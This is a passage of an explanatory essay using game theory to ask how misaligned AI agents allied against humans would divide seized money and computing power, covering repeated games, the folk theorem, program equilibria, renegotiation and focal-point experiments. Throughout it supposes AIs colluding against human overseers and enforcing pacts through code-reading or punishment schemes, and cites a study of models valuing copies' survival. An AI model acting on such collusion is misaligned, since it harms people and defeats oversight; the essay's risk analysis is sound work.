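# How AI agents would divide the gains from cooperating: many equilibria, bargaining and conflict

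## The question and the terms it needs

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Much of it deals with agents that can do better by cooperating but must settle how to divide the gains. Suppose several AI agents with different goals could gain by acting together against humans, for example by taking control of money and computing power that people now hold. The question is whether they would agree on who gets what.

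The website If Anyone Builds It predicts, in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, that AIs capable enough to matter would probably collude and split the resources among themselves. The essay *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* compares such AIs to rival colonial powers, which may hate each other but still find it easier to make deals with each other than with the people whose land they want.

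The other view is that AIs would come into conflict with one another, since those whose goals clash with human goals would probably clash with each other too. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) attributes a hopeful form of this view to the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, which predicts in its book *Gaming the Future* that a variety of AIs will reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution.

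Judging between these views takes some vocabulary, nearly all of it older than AI agents.

### Payoffs, equilibrium and the Prisoner's Dilemma

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an article on legal liability, uses "agent" for anything whose behaviour promotes particular goals, whether or not it is conscious. A payoff is a number that measures how well an outcome serves one agent's goal. Payoffs can be in any unit, but resources are a natural choice here. Arbel and colleagues point out that money and energy help with any goal, and that an AI cannot run without computing power. Resources used for one agent's goal are not available for another's, so the agents have something to divide.

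A strategy is a complete plan for what an agent will do in every situation that could arise in the game. A Nash equilibrium (or just equilibrium) is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. An equilibrium can still be bad for every agent, and the Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example.

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) used a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma to study agreements between states. With numbers filled in, the same game can describe AI agents. Agents A and B each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they gain a total of 1 per period, of which A gets a share z and B gets 1 − z. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 1.2 and the cooperator gets −1.3. If both defect, each gets −0.1. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

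| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | z, 1 − z | −1.3, 1.2 |
| **A defects** | 1.2, −1.3 | −0.1, −0.1 |

For example, A might supply computing power to a joint scheme while B supplies access to a system that neither could use alone. An agent defects if it uses the other's contribution while withholding its own.

With an equal split, z = 0.5, A gets 0.5 by cooperating and 1.2 by defecting if B cooperates. If B defects, A gets −1.3 by cooperating and −0.1 by defecting. So A does better by defecting whatever B does. The same is true for B, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round. Changing the split does not help, because even an agent that would receive the whole gain of 1 would do better to defect for 1.2.

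Mutual defection is also wasteful. An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no other outcome is better for one agent and worse for none. Mutual defection is inefficient because both agents do better under mutual cooperation at every z from 0 to 1. When only one agent defects, it gets 1.2 and the other gets −1.3, so defecting lowers their combined payoff from 1 to −0.1 as well as shifting some of it to the defector.

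An efficient split need not be fair. A split of 0.95 and 0.05 is as efficient as an even one, because giving B more would mean giving A less. Efficiency also depends only on the payoffs of the agents in the game, so a deal can be efficient for A and B but ruinous for the humans whose resources they are dividing.

### Repetition and patience

Agents can have a reason to keep a promise in this game only if they expect to meet again. In a repeated game, the same agents play the same game (the stage game) many times and can react to what happened before.

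How much the future weighs in their choices depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit received next period. A higher number means more patience. At a discount factor of 0.9, an income of 0.5 in every period from now on is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 today. At a discount factor of 0.5 the same income is worth only 1. (Fearon works in continuous time, where a discount rate r plays this part, and there a lower number means more patience.)

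Suppose both agents follow grim trigger, which means cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever. With an even split and a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the deal is worth 5 to A. Breaking it brings 1.2 once and then −0.1 in every later period. Those later losses have a present value of −0.9, so defecting is worth 0.3 in total. The same holds for B, so cooperation is an equilibrium. At a discount factor of 0.5, keeping the deal is worth 1 and breaking it is worth 1.1, so each agent would do better by defecting.

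In this example, a defector gains for one full period before the other agent responds. Fearon treats that lag as a measure of how hard an agreement is to monitor. If agents could detect and respond to a defection instantly, nobody would gain by defecting.

### Enforcing a deal, choosing a deal, agreeing on a deal

The grim trigger enforces a given deal by making each agent better off keeping it than breaking it. No court would uphold a pact between AI agents against humans, so, like states, they would need self-enforcing deals or some other way to bind themselves. But the calculation assumed that the agents get 0.5 each, and other splits pass the same test. If A gets 0.7 and B gets 0.3, those shares are worth 7 and 3 at a discount factor of 0.9, while either agent would get only 0.3 by defecting. The reverse split is just as stable, and a result called the folk theorem shows that a great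 many others are too.

When there are several equilibria, agents have to coordinate on one even if none of them cares which. Drivers can all keep left or all keep right, and either is fine as long as everyone does the same. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which two AI drivers followed different conventions. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, by then an old OpenAI model, to move right for emergency vehicles, as in the US, and another to move left, which the paper gives as the Indian convention. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without the special training failed in 2 of 40. Because the researchers built in the clash, the results are little evidence of how often it would arise by itself, but they do illustrate that agents with the same aim can still follow incompatible conventions. Such failures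 are called miscoordination, which means that agents act on mistaken expectations of one another and reach an outcome all of them would have avoided.

Communication usually solves a pure coordination problem. Hammond and colleagues note that when agents have the same preferences, one can announce what it will do and the others can follow, because the announcer has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate.

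Talking helps A and B much less if each wants the 0.7, because both can announce that they will take it. This is a bargaining problem, a situation with several stable agreements that all agents prefer to no agreement but rank differently. Fearon, who traces the idea to Nash and the economist Thomas Schelling, adds that real bargaining takes time, as the parties trade offers or hold out. Each side is also typically unsure of the least the other would accept, so either can bluff.

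The disagreement point is what each agent gets without an agreement. In the running example, it is −0.1 each per period. Relative to that point, A and B are dividing 1.2 per period rather than 1, and an agent with the smaller share of 0.3 is still 0.4 better off than with no deal. One agent may fare worse than the other without a deal. Fearon calls the party that fares better the more powerful one, because it has less to lose if they fail to agree.

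Fearon argued that states trying to cooperate first have to bargain over the terms, since almost any treaty can take many forms and the states will disagree about which is best. They then have to enforce whatever they settle on. Scholars of international relations had tended instead to ask whether a given issue, such as trade or arms control, was a Prisoner's Dilemma or a coordination game.

The two problems also affect each other. Serious bargaining would be pointless if no deal were enforceable, since either side could concede anything with no intention of honouring it, and there would be nothing to bargain over if only one deal were enforceable. Serious disputes over shares therefore arise among agents that have solved the enforcement problem or expect to. AI agents in an alliance would have more possible bargains to argue about if they could rely on each other to keep them.

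A failure to bargain and a failure to enforce an agreement can look the same from outside. In Fearon's model, two parties holding out for better terms lose as much per period as two parties that have given up on cooperating. Even after the parties agree, a shift in circumstances or relative power can lead one side to demand new terms.

### Agents with the same goal and agents with different goals

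So far A and B have each cared only about their own payoff. Suppose instead that they are two copies of one system, and that each considers a unit of resources equally good whichever of them holds it. Each agent's payoff is then the total. If both cooperate, each scores 1, whatever z is. If only one defects, each scores −0.1, and if both defect, each scores −0.2. Each copy now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Copies that share a goal can still miscoordinate, but they have nothing to divide and no motive to betray each other.

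Two agents have the same goal in this sense only if they rank the outcomes identically. Hammond and colleagues contrast two agents that both want a prize only one can win with two teammates who win it together or not at all, and only the teammates have the same goal.

Copies of an AI system do not necessarily share a goal. If the system's goal is that *this* instance should have as much computing power as possible, "this" refers to a different instance in each copy, much as "I" refers to a different person depending on who says it. Copies with such self-indexed goals have shares to argue over, just as strangers do. Arbel and colleagues allow that a cluster of AI instances may have identical goals, competing goals, or a mixture. Agents with wholly opposed goals have nothing to bargain over either, because whatever helps one hurts the other.

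Experiments can partly show how current models treat their own copies. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) tested three models in a simulated economy. Each instance earned credits by doing tasks, paid 10 credits a round for upkeep, and faced shutdown if its balance fell below zero. The model being tested chose between packages that paid different amounts to itself and to another instance.

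OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6 valued the other instance's credits as much as its own, whether the prompt called that instance its "continuation" or a "fork". Both words stood for a duplicate with the same context, and the descriptions were otherwise identical. Yet the model often accepted its own shutdown to give a continuation 10,000 extra credits, and almost never did so for a fork. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 valued nearly every counterpart's credits as much as its own, even when the counterpart was a model with different weights. Two agents that really valued each other's credits this way would have no reason to disagree over z.

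Different reasons for the generosity predict different behaviour once the agents' interests diverge. According to Perrault and Wilder, an agent that cares about its group for the group's sake should keep cooperating with a copy even when the copy's reward is opposed to its own, while an agent that cooperates only because copies share its goals should stop. They also warn that a change of framing can dramatically alter how current models behave, so the results are weak evidence about later systems. Even so, the results are enough to show that the assumption that copies will act as one needs support.

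### Stalling and fighting

Agents with different goals, or with goals indexed to themselves, can fail to settle their shares in two ways, and may do both at once. One way is to stall, which means forgoing joint gains while shares are unsettled. In the running example, each period of stalling leaves A and B worse off by a combined 1.2, because they miss a gain of 1 and lose 0.2 by not cooperating.

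Fighting means spending or destroying resources to win a larger share. Suppose each agent insists on 0.7 for itself. Winning gives an agent 0.7 per period and conceding gives it 0.3. The difference of 0.4 per period is worth 4 today at a discount factor of 0.9, so an agent sure of victory could spend anything less than 4 on fighting and still do better than by conceding. If both spend 3, the winner ends with 4 and the loser with nothing, whereas they would have had 10 to share if they had agreed peacefully on any split.

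Hammond and colleagues use the word "conflict" for any inefficient outcome among agents whose goals are neither identical nor wholly opposed, so it covers both stalling and fighting. The difference between the two could matter a lot to people. Agents that stall over a joint move against people have not yet acted, but agents that fight each other could harm people who have no part in the dispute.

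## How the folk theorem makes many divisions stable

A deal can only get so lopsided before A or B would rather break it, and the limit depends on how patient they are. The limit is easy to calculate under the grim trigger.

It helps to work with averages. Multiplying a present value by 1 − d, where d is the discount factor, turns it into an average payoff per period, so a steady income of 0.5 averages 0.5 however patient the agent is. If A keeps a deal that gives it a share z, it averages z. If A defects, it gets 1.2 once and −0.1 in every later period, which averages 1.2(1 − d) − 0.1d. So A keeps the deal if

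z ≥ 1.2(1 − d) − 0.1d

and B keeps it if 1 − z passes the same test.

| Discount factor | Smallest share an agent accepts | Stable splits | Value today of the gap between an agent's best and worst stable split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | none | – |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 42/58 to 58/42 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.29 | 29/71 to 71/29 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 16/84 to 84/16 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 3/97 to 97/3 | 9.4 |

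At a discount factor of 0.5, each agent would need 55% of the gain to stay honest, so no split satisfies both. Cooperation becomes possible at about 0.54, but only with an even split. Above about 0.92, even an agent that gets nothing keeps the deal, because zero is better than −0.1 per period.

Patience makes cooperation enforceable, but it also gives the agents more to dispute. As the discount factor rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the present value of the joint gain rises from 2.5 to 10, and the part of it that could stably go to either agent rises from 16% to 94%. Fearon's model of why agreements take so long builds on this link.

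### The general result

Something similar holds in almost any repeated game. Game theorists call this the folk theorem because they knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it.

Payoffs are feasible if the agents could average them by repeating one combination of actions or by rotating among several. With rotation, agents can disagree about how to divide the gains even if the split is fixed. If z were fixed at 0.5, for example, A and B could still agree that A may defect in every fourth period while B goes on cooperating. A would then average about 0.675 and B about 0.05.

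An agent's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it best responds to their actions. In the running example, this is −0.1 for each agent, the payoff from mutual defection. Feasible payoffs are strictly individually rational if they give every agent more than its minmax payoff.

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) give the classical version in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. For any feasible and individually rational payoffs, if the agents are patient enough, the infinitely repeated game has a Nash equilibrium that gives them those payoffs on average. How patient they need to be depends on the payoffs. In the table, a 42/58 split needs a discount factor of 0.6, and a 3/97 split needs 0.9.

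In the proof, the agents play whatever actions produce the chosen payoffs. If one deviates, the others hold it to its minmax payoff forever. A deviation brings at most a one-off gain, and a sufficiently patient agent cares more about the permanent loss.

In the running example, every split from 0/100 to 100/0 gives both agents more than −0.1, so the theorem covers them all. It also covers wasteful outcomes. For example, A and B could be stuck in an equilibrium where they cooperate only every other period and average about 0.2 each, because each expects to be punished for doing anything else.

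### Threats that agents would carry out

A weakness of the classical theorem is that its Nash equilibria can rest on threats that nobody would want to carry out, because in equilibrium nobody has to. If holding A to its minmax payoff would greatly reduce B's own payoff, A may doubt that B would do it. Game theorists therefore often require a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies are still an equilibrium after every possible history, including one in which somebody has cheated.

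In 1971, the economist James Friedman found a simple way to meet this standard. After any deviation, the agents switch to an equilibrium of the stage game and repeat it forever. No agent has a reason to abandon this punishment, because each is doing the best it can against the others. Friedman proved that patient agents can sustain any feasible payoffs that are better for everyone than those of some equilibrium of the stage game. The grim trigger in the running example is this construction, with mutual defection as the punishment.

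Friedman's theorem does not cover outcomes that are worse for some agent than the stage-game equilibrium. In the running example, this excludes no individually rational outcome, because the minmax payoff equals the equilibrium payoff. Suppose, however, that each agent could also sabotage the other, lowering its own payoff and leaving the victim with −0.5 whatever the victim did. Mutual defection would still be an equilibrium of a single round, but the minmax payoff would fall to −0.5. A deal that gave A an average of −0.3, which is worse than no deal, would then be individually rational, but Friedman's theorem would not cover it.

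Fudenberg and Maskin showed that patient agents can sustain such deals too. If one of two agents deviates, each holds the other down to its minmax payoff for a fixed number of periods, and then both return to the original deal. Punishing may lower an agent's own payoff, but if it stops early, the punishment starts over and the agent has to wait longer for the deal to resume.

With three or more agents this can fail, because there may be no set of actions that keeps every agent's payoff down at once. In Fudenberg and Maskin's solution, the other agents punish a deviator for long enough to wipe out its gain, and then receive a small bonus for having done so. This requires full dimensionality, which roughly means that one agent's payoff can be raised or lowered without all the others' payoffs moving with it.

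They also give a game in which the condition does not hold. Three agents each choose between two options, and each gets 1 if all three choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two agents can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, so the minmax payoff is 0. But at any discount factor below 1, no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the agents an average payoff below 1/4. Since all three always get the same payoff, the punishers lose as much as the agent they punish, and any reward for punishing would go to that agent too.

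The exception rarely applies to disputes over shares. Full dimensionality fails here because the agents' interests coincide completely, so they have nothing to divide. The condition normally holds when shares can move from one agent to another and the agents can also waste some of the total.

Fudenberg and Maskin found that many divisions can be stable even when A and B know which round is the last, as long as each has a little doubt about the other's rationality. Without that doubt, both would defect in the last round, whatever happened before. Nothing they did in the second-to-last round could then affect the last one, so they would defect there too, and so on back to the first round. But suppose A thinks there is a small chance that B is a type that always sticks to a certain deal until someone breaks it. In a long enough game, A then does better by going along with that deal until near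 the end. Different kinds of suspected irrationality support different deals, and together they cover the whole set of outcomes of the infinite game.

### What the theorem leaves open

The folk theorem describes what agents could sustain, but it gives no reason to expect any particular division, or even to expect cooperation. If B defects in every round no matter what A does, A can do no better than defect in every round too. The same is true with the roles reversed, so permanent defection is an equilibrium at every discount factor.

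Two agents can end up in conflict even if each plays a strategy that belongs to some equilibrium. Suppose A plays a grim trigger strategy built around a 70/30 split in A's favour, and B plays one built around a 70/30 split in B's favour. Each treats the other's claim as a breach and starts punishing. At a discount factor of 0.9, each ends up with −1 in present value, when they could have shared 10.

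Stricter requirements on punishments might shrink the set of equilibria. The grim trigger is weak because punishing A forever hurts B as much as it hurts A. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, point out that if the two can talk after a defection, one might suggest overlooking it and continuing to cooperate. If both expect this, the threat of permanent punishment does little to deter defection.

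Farrell and Maskin call a subgame-perfect equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if it never prescribes one course of play when both agents would strictly prefer another that it prescribes after a different history. The grim trigger fails this test because, after a defection, both agents would rather return to the original deal.

For two agents, they showed that patient players can sustain a given pair of payoffs in this way if there is a suitable punishment for each of them. The culprit must get less than its normal payoff even if it responds to the punishment as well as it can, and the other agent must get at least its own normal payoff. (Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, found a mistake in one step of the proof and repaired it. The conditions themselves still hold.)

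In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a suitable punishment is for the cheater to cooperate for a while as the other player defects. Suppose A breaks an even split at a discount factor of 0.9, and the punishment lasts one period. A gains 0.7 by cheating and then loses 1.8 one period later, which is worth 1.62 today, so cheating leaves A worse off. A also has a reason to accept the punishment, because serving it and then resuming the deal is worth 3.2, while refusing and facing the same punishment a period later is worth 2.78. B has no reason to skip the punishment, because it gets 1.2 during it instead of its usual 0.5.

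This one-period penance supports every split from 4/96 to 96/4, while the grim trigger supports every split from 3/97 to 97/3. So the possibility of renegotiation changes how A and B would enforce a deal but hardly affects which deals they can enforce. Farrell and Maskin found that in their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, sufficiently patient agents can still reach every feasible and individually rational pair of payoffs.

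Permanent defection passes the weak test too, since it prescribes the same thing after every history and so offers nothing better to switch to. Farrell and Maskin therefore propose a stronger test, which rules out an equilibrium if both agents would, at any point, prefer some other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. For patient agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, this gets rid of permanent defection. But every efficient division survives, because no efficient division is better for *both* agents than another. (In some games no equilibrium passes the stronger test at all.)

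Renegotiation does narrow the range of stable divisions in some other games. Farrell and Maskin consider two firms that collude to keep prices high. If the firms compete by setting prices, each must get at least about 32% of the joint profit for full collusion to be weakly renegotiation-proof. If they compete by choosing how much to produce, the minimum is about 11%. Without the possibility of renegotiation, any positive share would be enough for patient firms. The range narrows because a firm being punished can undercut its rival, which makes it hard to keep the punished firm's profit low while keeping the rival's high. Even so, the price-setting firms could settle on any split from about 32/68 to 68/32, and they would need something else, such as a focal point (an outcome that each expects the other to find obvious), to choose one.

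### Other routes to cooperation

So far the agents have relied on the prospect of meeting again to enforce a deal. AI agents may have other ways to enforce one, some of which work even if they meet only once, but these also allow many equilibria.

Agents that can read each other's source code can sustain cooperation even in a one-shot game. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a computer program that can read the other players' programs before it chooses an action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, so neither gains by switching.

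The same method works for any split. A and B could both submit a program that cooperates on 70/30 terms if the texts match, or both submit one that cooperates on 30/70 terms if they match. Each pair of matching programs is an equilibrium, no matter how patient the agents are. If A submits the 70/30 program and B submits the 30/70 one, however, the texts differ and both defect. Reading each other's code solves the enforcement problem, but A and B still have to agree on which program to submit.

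Tennenholtz proved that, for any finite game with any number of players, the possible payoffs in a program equilibrium are exactly the feasible and individually rational ones. Individually rational here means that each player gets at least its minmax payoff. If one player's program differs from the agreed text, the other programs hold that player to its minmax payoff. "Feasible" has a narrower meaning than before, because the players randomise independently and have no later rounds in which to take turns.

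That restriction can reduce the players' payoffs. In a game from *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, two firms decide whether to enter a market. A firm gets 10 if it enters alone, 1 if both enter, and 0 if it stays out. In a repeated game, the firms could take turns entering and average 5 each. In a single round, if they randomise independently and enter with the same probability, they can expect at most about 2.8 each.

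Kalai and colleagues get around this with conditional commitments. Each of two players may choose a device, such as a lawyer, a contract or a published pricing rule, that picks an action based on which device the other player chose. The commitment is voluntary, as either player can ignore the devices and play the game directly. The devices respond to each other and never to the final actions, because promises that depend on final actions can be circular. For example, if two shops both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements.

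In Kalai and colleagues' construction, each player's device specifies a joint plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. The two players' numbers together act as a lottery that neither can rig alone, so the firms can in effect toss a fair coin for the market and expect 5 each. Kalai and colleagues proved that, for any finite two-player game, a single set of devices has equilibria that include every individually rational joint plan. Tossing a coin weighted 70/30 is therefore also an equilibrium.

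Agents that reason alike may be able to cooperate without contracts or communication. If two copies of a program play a Prisoner's Dilemma, neither can influence the other, but each can take its own choice as strong evidence of what the other will choose. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studies this kind of cooperation among agents too far apart in the universe to interact.

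The relevant concept is the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibrium. This is a shared belief about what all the agents will do, in which every action an agent might take is the best one for it, given what taking that action would indicate about the others. Treutlein proved that any definite plan of action is a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for every agent as some ordinary equilibrium. Spohn had shown this for two players. The proof uses the belief that if any agent departs from the plan, the others will play the ordinary equilibrium. In the running example, A might believe that B will go along with 70/30 if A does and will defect if A does not. Given that belief, A should go along, but the corresponding belief about 30/70 would give A just as much reason to go along with 30/70.

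Every ordinary equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium. These agents also need to share a belief without ever having talked. Treutlein considers that assumption too restrictive unless something produces the common belief, such as repeated interaction or agents simulating one another. To choose among the outcomes, Treutlein looks to bargaining theory.

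The last case is again a repeated game. In *Who Is Really Playing?*, Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026) imagine a few language models that each advise a large population of clients. The clients play many simultaneous copies of some game and always follow the advice. Each model tries to maximise its own clients' total payoff. The models see what their clients' opponents did, but not which model advised those opponents.

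This makes cheating hard to punish. In one of their examples, a planner, a burglar and a driver have carried out a heist, and each blames one of the other two when talking to investigators. If each of them gets one accusation, all go free with a payoff of 0. If two accuse the third, the third pays a fine and gets −2.1, while the accusers get 1 each. Three models advise the clients, and each model advises 80% of the clients in one role and 10% in each of the others. Suppose the models have settled on a circle of blame in which everyone goes free, and then 1% too many burglars name the planner. All three models advise some burglars, so nobody can tell which model cheated.

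The solution is to review the models one at a time. The model under review occasionally makes a prescribed test move, at random moments the others cannot predict. If another model cheats often enough to profit, some of its cheating will soon coincide with a test, and together they will cause a larger disturbance than the reviewed model could have caused alone. That clears the reviewed model, and the review passes to the next one. If the disturbances are small enough for the reviewed model to have caused alone but come too often, the others conclude that it is cheating and punish it for a set time.

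With this method, Shaki and colleagues proved a folk theorem for such models. For any feasible and individually rational payoffs, sufficiently patient models have strategies that come arbitrarily close to those payoffs, and no model could gain more than a tiny amount by deviating from its strategy. The researchers present the result as theory about a possible future, not as a description of current deployments. The result would be weaker if clients ignored some of the advice.

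The theorem allows other outcomes besides the equal treatment in the heist example. For instance, the models could agree that drivers take the blame in every third heist. The model that mainly advises drivers would then average about −0.49. If it refused, the other two could push it down to −0.59 or lower, so the models can sustain this arrangement too if they are patient enough.

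## How shared expectations and learning settle on one outcome

The folk theorem gives A and B many stable deals but no way to pick one. People face the same problem when they divide land, money or household chores, and they often solve it. Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that they do so by using details that don't affect anyone's payoff.

In one of Schelling's examples, two army commanders want to stop advancing before they have to fight, but they cannot talk to each other. If a river or ridge lies between them, each may expect the other to stop there, partly because each thinks the other has the same expectation. The river or ridge is then a focal point.

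Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) explain Schelling's view in their review of the evidence, *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*. Schelling thought that a rational commander would accept a river as the boundary, even if it left the other army with most of the good land, because both sides would expect that outcome.

Whether B should go along with an unfavourable cue depends on how sure it is that A will follow the cue too. Suppose A and B can split a gain of 1 per period either 70/30 or 30/70, and each gets −0.1 per period if they aim for different deals. A joined the scheme first, and both notice that this might be a reason to give A more. If B thinks that A will aim for 70/30 with probability p, going along is worth 0.3p − 0.1(1 − p) to B, and holding out for 30/70 is worth 0.7(1 − p) − 0.1p. Going along is better if p is above about 67%. The threshold is about 54% for a 55/45 split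 and about 88% for a 95/5 split. So a cue that favours a very lopsided split works only if the agent who gets less is very confident that the other will insist on it.

Precedent can work in the same way. If A and B split their last gain 60/40, each may expect 60/40 again, whatever the reason for the first split. Schelling expected cues to matter even when the parties can talk, as long as they face a deadline. At the last moment neither has time to reply again, so each has to guess what the other will do. If both know which deal they would guess at that point, neither will accept a worse one earlier.

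### Equal shares, but equal in what?

When two people divide a sum of money, half each is the obvious split. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount. But according to Isoni and colleagues, average offers are often 40–50% of the total, the most common offer is often exactly half, and responders often reject offers below 20%. People may offer half because they think the responder expects it, but they may also dislike unequal outcomes or feel bound by a norm of sharing. AI agents might not have the last two motives.

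People who agree to split equally can still disagree about what to equalise. In experiments by the economist Alvin Roth and colleagues, pairs bargained over how to divide 100 lottery tickets, each giving its holder a 1% chance of winning their own prize. If one prize is $20 and the other $5, an even split of the tickets gives expected winnings of $10 and $2.50, while a 20/80 split gives both $4. Even splits of the tickets were particularly common when each person knew only their own prize. When both people knew both prizes, they often equalised their expected winnings instead. A later experiment found that this shift depended mainly on whether the person with the smaller prize knew about the difference.

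Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1992) set two ideas of fairness against each other in a card game (also described by Isoni and colleagues). Two players got four cards each from a pack of four aces and four twos. The four aces together were worth £10. Without talking, each player demanded a sum of money, and both got what they asked for if the demands totalled no more than £10. When each player held two aces, 95% of players demanded £5.

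When one player held three aces and the other held one, dividing the £10 by contribution would have given them £7.50 and £2.50, but £5 each was still an obvious answer. Of the players with three aces, 52% demanded £5, 24% demanded £6 and 12% demanded £7.50. Of those with one ace, 48% demanded £5 and 33% demanded £2.50. On these figures, at least 17% of random pairs would have demanded more than £10 in total and got nothing, and another 17% would have left £2.50 unclaimed.

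AI agents could have even more things to equalise. If they were dividing territory, equal areas could contain very unequal amounts of energy. Or suppose agent A supplies three quarters of the computing power for a joint scheme with agent B, and each unit of the gain does twice as much for A's goal as for B's. An even split gives A 50% of the gain, a split in proportion to contributions gives it 75%, and a split that benefits both goals equally gives it about 33%. Both agents could sincerely propose an equal split and still prefer different divisions. Benefiting both goals equally also requires a common unit for measuring progress towards different goals, which the agents may not have.

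### How conflicting interests weaken focal points

Experimenters separate focal points from a taste for fairness by using cues that nobody would want for their own sake, such as the letters X and Y. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich asked pairs of players to choose X or Y without talking, and paid them only if they chose the same letter. In one version, each player got $5 for a match on either letter. In the others, one player got $5 and the other got more, and the letter they matched on determined who got more.

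| Larger payoff | Players who chose X | Chance that two random players match |
|---|---|---|
| $5 (no conflict) | 76% | 64% |
| $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $10 | 48% | 47% |

Every version with a conflict did worse than chance, since players who tossed coins would have matched half the time. By the calculation above, a gap of 10 cents should hardly matter, because a player offered $5 rather than $5.10 should follow the label if the other player is more than 50.5% likely to follow it. But the gap seems to have changed what players expected of each other, and two patterns of choice led to mismatches. With a 10-cent gap, the players whom X favoured were less likely than the others to choose it. With a larger gap, most players on both sides chose the letter that paid them more.

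Crawford and colleagues suggest that players reason only a few steps ahead, starting from a guess about what a less sophisticated player would do, and use labels only to break ties. A later experiment by Faillo and colleagues shows that this cannot be the whole explanation. Two options each paid one player 10 and the other 9, with each option favouring a different player, and a third paid both players 9. The few-steps model predicts that hardly anyone would choose the third option, but 69% did. When the third option instead paid one player 9 and the other 8, only 5.6% chose it, although it was still the odd one out.

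Raising the stakes does not help either when the players' payoffs are unequal. Parravano and Poulsen found in *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games* (2015) that larger payoffs made players coordinate better on a salient label only when both players received the same payoff. The result for unequal payoffs makes sense for a player who follows the earlier calculation, because multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the threshold unchanged.

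Cues worked better in an experiment that looked more like bargaining. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013) showed each pair of players two discs worth money and a base for each player. The players claimed discs without talking, and both got nothing if they claimed the same one. In some games each base had a disc close to it, and in others both discs were equally far from both bases. The table below gives the share of the available money that players could expect to earn.

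| Values of the two discs | With a disc close to each base | With no such cue |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84% | 47% |
| 6 and 5 | 65% | 49% |
| 8 and 3 | 51% | 46% |
| 10 and 1 | 37% | 35% |

People did accept smaller shares because of where a disc lay, which led to systematically unequal payoffs. But the effect of location shrank as the gap between the discs' values grew, and it was no longer statistically significant at 10 and 1. A wider gap also raises the minimum probability that the other player will claim the larger disc at which a player should settle for the smaller one, from 55% at 6 and 5 to 91% at 10 and 1. *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (Isoni and Sugden, 2025) again found that players were more likely to claim near discs than far ones, but some players favoured by the layout did not take advantage of it.

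Pairs fail to agree mainly because the players conflict over which deal to choose, not because the deals are unequal. The review by Isoni and colleagues describes a game in which both possible agreements gave the same player more, so the players had no such conflict. Pairs agreed more often in that game than in games with a conflict, even when one player got 17 and the other 4.

Hiding the conflict of interest does not help players coordinate either. In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (2019), Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues told some players only their own payoff from each disc. These players used that information even though it could not help them coordinate, and they coordinated no better than players who knew that their interests conflicted.

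Talking helps much more. In a 2014 version of the disc game, which Isoni and colleagues also review, pairs had 90 seconds to exchange proposals and counter-proposals. They rarely left discs unclaimed, and they tended to choose the most equal split that used all the money. The layout mattered mostly when the shares could not be equal, because it influenced who got the larger one.

When only one player can communicate, the players can settle on the outcome that player prefers. Cooper and colleagues (1993) used a game with two equilibria, one worth 600 points to the first player and 200 to the second, and one with those payoffs reversed. Without a cue, pairs reached the first player's favourite 19% of the time. They reached it 62% of the time when the first player moved first but the second could not see the move, and 96% of the time when the first player could send a non-binding message. A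 and B would therefore both want to be the sender.

### Choosing the less risky deal

If no cue stands out, agents can still compare deals by how risky each one is to aim for. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten (1988) formalised this idea as risk dominance. Suppose A and B have narrowed their options to 50/50 and 90/10, and each has to prepare for one without knowing what the other will do.

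| | B prepares for 50/50 | B prepares for 90/10 |
|---|---|---|
| **A prepares for 50/50** | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.1, −0.1 |
| **A prepares for 90/10** | −0.1, −0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 |

Compared with a mismatch, A gains 0.6 if both agents prepare for 50/50 and 1.0 if both prepare for 90/10. A should therefore prepare for 50/50 only if it thinks the probability that B will do so is above 1.0/1.6, or 62.5%. B gains 0.6 from 50/50 and only 0.2 from 90/10, so it should prepare for 50/50 if it thinks the probability that A will do so is above 0.2/0.8, or 25%.

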